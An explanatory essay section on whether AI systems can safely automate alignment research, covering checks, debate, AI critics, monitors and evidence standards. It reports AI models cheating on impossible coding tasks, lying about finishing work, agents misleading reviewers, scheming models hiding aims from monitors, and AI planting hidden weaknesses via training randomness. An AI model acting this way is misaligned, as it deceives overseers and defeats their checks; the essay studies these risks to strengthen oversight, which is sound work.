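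A safety assessment also has to combine many results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50 percent beforehand, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds that the model isn't scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent.

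But all ten papers may assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the overseer, after reading them, still sees a 20 percent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then 0.8 × 0.1 percent + 0.2 × 50 percent, or about 10 percent. An overseer who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of about a hundred, even if nobody had made a mistake in any single paper.

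### Leike's case that judging is easier

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that judging work is usually easier than producing it. For example, football fans can tell who is winning, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. If the same holds for alignment research, people could leave most of the research to AI and focus on checking it.

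He also pointed to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. By his estimate, writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewers spend about 12 hours on each. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they made the same accept-or-reject decision on 77 percent of them.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 percent, mostly because both would reject the same ones. If real committees each accept a quarter and disagree about 23 percent, each accepts about 11.5 percent that the other rejects, or nearly half of its acceptances. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right, since they could share a mistaken idea of good research.

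Leike added that if people can't recognize good alignment research, human researchers are in trouble too, because whoever solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. This doesn't show that people can recognize good research, only that they need to. They could also be convinced too easily and adopt a proposal with flaws nobody had spotted.

He named two conditions under which his principle might fail. One is deliberate deception. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would approve the code. The other is a lack of real-world feedback. If a program is too dangerous to run before someone approves it, finding a hidden flaw may take more work than rewriting the program from scratch.

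### Wentworth's and Yudkowsky's doubts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth offers the halting problem as a counterexample to the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. Writing a program that stops is easy, but checking whether a given program will stop can be impossible. He thinks checking seems easier in general because people remember problems with checkable answers, such as equations and passwords.

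Paul Christiano, who has designed several methods for supervising AI, replied that an overseer doesn't have to accept every program. If it isn't obvious that a program stops, the overseer can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. That works whenever such a program exists. But an alignment method that depends on a new framework may not have a version that is clear to the overseer, in which case an overseer who sends back everything unclear will reject the method even if it is right.

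Wentworth also makes a counting argument. Only a small fraction of the possible ten-page alignment proposals that look good are good, so an author who aims only to look good will almost certainly write a bad one. But wrong mathematical proofs that look right must also vastly outnumber correct ones, and mathematicians still mostly publish true theorems because they don't choose at random among proofs that look right. The argument therefore depends on how the author searches for a proposal. Wentworth answers that human authors can observe and trust their own thinking, while an AI could more easily present a line of reasoning it hadn't followed.

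Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that developers can train an AI to solve a problem if judges can tell whether it has been solved. Otherwise, training will reward answers that exploit the flaws in their judgment. He imagines a foundation that expects advanced AI to be decades away and runs an essay contest to find its own mistakes. The judges keep giving the prize to essays that say there is even less to worry about, so an AI trained on their verdicts would learn to reassure them.

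Yudkowsky's objection is hard to answer if the judges' verdicts are the only training signal. Developers can also train an AI on problems with known answers and hope that its skill and honesty carry over to problems without them. The objection doesn't rule out this approach, but it means that the judges' approval can't show whether the training worked.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth puts "significantly-nonzero probability" on successfully handing most alignment work to AI, though he doesn't expect it to work most of the time.

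By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and was more optimistic about alignment than ever. But in *Alignment is not solved* he reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team had focused its supervision work on them for much of 2025. He expects that people can read the work of an AI about as good at alignment research as they are, because it is their own field. That is plausible for the first such systems. He calls the problem unsolved for later systems, when people no longer understand what the models are doing.

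### Which alignment research people can judge

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Much of this dispute instead treats alignment research as a single kind of work.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | An agreed measurement | Making a model flatter its users less often |
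| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Arguing that a much more capable model will be safe |

The categories depend on how work can be tested, not on how original it is. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. He thinks people have judged normal science well but have a poor record in fields like philosophy and futurism, where disagreements last for generations.

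In a discussion of Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that normal science also needs conceptual thinking, so companies will have to make AI good at it anyway. Carlsmith agreed, but said scientists can check that thinking against experiments. That seems right, and it is also why skill at conceptual thinking in physics might not carry over to safety arguments that nobody can test.

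Carlsmith plans to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether an AI's help lets those people catch the mistakes. He concedes that evidence from such exercises may not carry over to the arguments that matter most.

There is now good evidence for the first part of the plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten measurable problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received scores on several benchmarks without seeing the test questions. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't been told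 about. When agents could optimize only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

The best AI method also beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts. They also warn that the findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The experiment therefore supports Carlsmith's optimism about the top row of his table but provides little evidence about the bottom row.

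### Judging the author instead of the work

When people can't judge a piece of work, they can look at the process that produced it. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes Bob's detailed, consistent alibi partly because Bob probably couldn't invent one that good. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

This kind of evidence is harder to get for AI than for a human colleague, who usually wants to do good research. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study in which researchers annotated 619 attempts by AI agents at laboratory reasoning tasks, such as identifying the chemicals in a solution. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68 percent of the attempts. When evidence contradicted their answers, they revised them accordingly in only 26 percent of cases. These results show why an overseer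 should look at more than final answers. The study didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, so its figures probably don't describe the best current systems.

An AI's written explanation of how it reached a conclusion may be a poor record of what it did. Science News cites research by Subbarao Kambhampati and others in which models reached right answers through wrong intermediate steps, and wrong answers through right ones.

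### Wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured what happens when developers train a model on human approval. They gave people a few minutes to judge the model's computer programs and its answers to questions about long passages. After the training, people approved of its work more often, but the model was no better at the tasks, so they accepted more wrong answers. The models were much weaker than today's and the evaluators were short of time. Still, Yudkowsky's argument implies this effect, and it appeared on tasks where other people knew the right answers.

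More recent figures measure model behavior rather than how often people are fooled. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 percent of samples. An impossible task leaves no honest way to pass, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. But an overseer who can't follow a research problem may not know whether it is impossible.

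*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) documents the opposite error, in which experts judge correct work to be wrong. It gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and the answers, which were mostly numbers that nobody could guess. The best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. It had at first seemed to miss several more, but when the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in every case.

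These experts had the framework, and each problem had one right answer, but they still marked correct work wrong at first. Suppose experts get 6 percent of such problems wrong, the AI gets 2 percent wrong, and their mistakes are independent. When exactly one of them is wrong, the AI is right about three times out of four, so an overseer who blamed the AI for every disagreement would usually be wrong.

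The experts found their errors because the two answers differed. If an agent and an expert had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to recheck them. Comparing answers let Chandra and colleagues correct false rejections, but they had no similar way to find false acceptances. Their result also covers only calculations with definite answers. They say current agents lack physicists' sense of which problems are interesting.

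### AI critics and debate

An overseer can also ask other AI systems to look for mistakes. Christiano points out that it is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm one after someone has found it. Leike cites an early experiment in which criticism written by a model helped people find 50 percent more flaws. The task wasn't hard for people, however, so the experiment doesn't show how much a critic helps someone who can't do the task at all. Finding more flaws could also lead an overseer to reject sound work more often, since even good research has flaws.

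In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. If one debater's claim is false, at least one of the claims supporting it must also be false. The opponent points out that supporting claim, the first debater defends it with smaller claims, and they continue until the judge can check the claim in dispute.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Judges did better with a debate than without one. But these judges lacked information rather than concepts, so a debater could help them by quoting the story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tried a wider range of tasks. When the judge couldn't see the source text, debate worked better than having the judge answer directly, but the results were mixed when nothing was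 hidden. The mixed results are discouraging for overseers who have all the data and still can't follow the argument.

Debate also has a theoretical weakness, because a long argument can contain an error that neither debater can locate. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

A quick calculation can show that a 600-digit product of two large primes isn't prime without revealing either factor. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, which means that it has no divisor between 2 and its square root. To support this, the dishonest debater splits the range in two and claims that neither part contains a divisor. One of those claims is false, but the honest debater, who knows only that the number isn't prime, can't tell which. If the honest debater challenges the true claim, they lose. Otherwise the dishonest debater splits the challenged part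 in two and makes the same claims about the new parts. If the honest debater guesses at random each time, the chance of choosing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

A judge who knew the quick calculation could settle the question at once, but a judge who doesn't know it has two bad options. The judge can reject an argument whenever the opponent insists it has an error somewhere, but then an opponent can block any long argument, including a correct one. Or the judge can accept an argument whenever the opponent can't say where the error is, but then this false argument passes.

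In 2025 Irving and two colleagues proposed a form of debate that avoids some obfuscated arguments by having one side estimate how likely each supporting claim is. Their guarantee holds only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in those estimates, so it doesn't cover some correct arguments.

Irving also co-wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which questions whether existing forms of debate can handle safety assessments. Debate suits deductive arguments, where one bad step invalidates the argument. But a safety assessment weighs many uncertain results, and the main mistake may be treating them as independent. In the example of the ten papers, an opponent could examine each paper and find nothing wrong.

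### When the AI learns to pass the check

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 alignment proposals, of which 20 are sound. A check passes 90 percent of the sound proposals and 10 percent of the unsound ones. It therefore approves 18 sound proposals and 98 unsound ones, so 15.5 percent of the approved proposals are sound.

Now the developers reward the AI for passing the check, and it learns to make unsound proposals more convincing. If 294 of the unsound proposals (30 percent) pass, only 18 of the 312 approved proposals (5.8 percent) are sound. The check's likelihood ratio then falls from 9 to 3.

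The approval rate has risen from 11.6 to 31.2 percent, which looks like progress to someone watching only that rate. Training may also have improved the proposals, but the number of sound proposals would have to nearly triple, from 20 to about 58, to bring the share of approved proposals that are sound back to 15.5 percent.

Something like this may have happened in a small way in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. They rejected any training method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their samples were small, so the check for instruction-following could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten main problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. This could happen without the agents intending it, because methods that gave up as much ability as the check allowed could still reach the top of the rankings.

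Developers can protect themselves by keeping a second check out of training. If it is independent of the first and as good as the first used to be, about 16 sound and 29 unsound proposals will pass both, so about 36 percent of those will be sound. Developers have to use the second check sparingly, because if they keep retraining the AI until it passes, they are selecting for whatever the check misses.

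They can also slip proposals with known flaws into the pile and count how many pass. If 30 of 100 pass, the check has become weaker. If only 10 pass, the check may still miss flaws in the AI's own proposals, because the AI may have learned to produce flaws that people wouldn't think to plant.

### How an AI author differs from a human one

In some ways an AI is easier to assess than an unknown human author. An overseer can question an AI as often as they like, which nobody could do with Wegener, and can compare answers from copies that haven't seen one another's. Overseers can also test it on research that people finished after its training data ended. If it repeatedly reproduces results it couldn't have read, it has a track record of a kind that no unknown outsider had.

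Chen and colleagues also required each agent, before seeing any results, to write a short paper describing its method and its reasons. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code, and the agent couldn't change the paper afterward. That prevented agents from inventing a rationale once they knew what had worked.

The same experiment illustrates the disadvantages. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all runs, far more than people could check by rerunning them. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of them (2.4 percent). In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer, for instance by disguising a plan that the rules prohibited. None of the 39 were among the methods that the researchers reported. But the agents and the monitor were both built on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots, and the monitor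 may have missed other cases.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistake. One *TheoPhysEval* problem concerned a black hole in four dimensions. Agents running Google's Gemini and the Chinese model GLM both used formulas from a published paper that hold only in five dimensions. Without internet access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek all calculated lengths where the problem required areas. An overseer who took agreement among three separately built models as strong confirmation would have been misled about the method.

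A reader of Leike's 2026 post argued that this threatens the way science normally corrects itself. Separate groups usually make different mistakes and criticize one another, but that protection weakens if closely related models do most of the research. The reader added that researchers make small judgments throughout the process, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can isolate them for checking. Leike replied that most of those judgments don't matter much, and that for a while people will still review the important results and can correct errors they see repeatedly. His reply is reasonable for errors that people can recognize, but it doesn't address mistakes that the models share and people can't see.

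### Standards of evidence for different decisions

An overseer can investigate a proposal without first accepting or rejecting it. As with other heterodox claims, investigating it requires far less confidence that it is correct than relying on it does.

| Decision | What a mistake leads to | Reasonable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Wasted time | A small chance of success, and a test strict enough to expose a failure |
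| Publish | Misled readers | A clear claim, the data and code, and a statement of what people have checked and understood |
| Rely on it reversibly | Damage that people can notice and limit | Success on tests kept out of training, close monitoring and a tested way to undo the change |
| Rely on it irreversibly | Damage that nobody can undo | Several lines of evidence with different assumptions, and experts outside the project who can explain the main argument, or a formal proof of a readable statement that covers the risk |

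Suppose a sound alignment method would bring a benefit of 100 units, an unsound one would do 1,000 units of harm, and a strict investigation takes 1 unit. Even the proposals that are only 5.8 percent likely to be sound are worth investigating. Relying on a proposal irreversibly would require it to be about 91 percent likely to be sound. If monitoring and a quick reversal would prevent 95 percent of the harm, the harm falls to 50 units and the threshold to 33 percent. A proposal that had passed both checks, at 36 percent, would be just above that threshold. To justify irreversible use, it would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 18.

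The loss also depends on what the new method replaces. An extra monitor that runs alongside the existing safeguards does little harm if it fails, provided nobody becomes less careful because of it. An overseer can therefore adopt it on modest evidence without understanding how it works. Semmelweis's chlorine washing was similar. A method that lets a developer remove an existing safeguard needs much stronger evidence. Rejecting a proposal can also be risky, because the developer may release the next model anyway, with older methods that work less well.

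Reversible use is hardest to guarantee when the danger is scheming. A model that hides its aims could behave well throughout a trial, so the developers would learn little from it and might not know there was anything to reverse. Carlsmith therefore thinks overseers need higher standards when they can't rule out scheming. For such a model, the overseer shouldn't assume that monitoring will prevent 95 percent of the harm unless the monitoring has caught models deliberately trained to hide their aims.

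Reliance can also become irreversible gradually. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is safe. If each assessment independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60 percent. A company could withdraw the first model after finding a mistake, but by then later models might depend on its conclusions. The standard for irreversible use should therefore apply as soon as a model's judgment helps decide whether its successor is safe.
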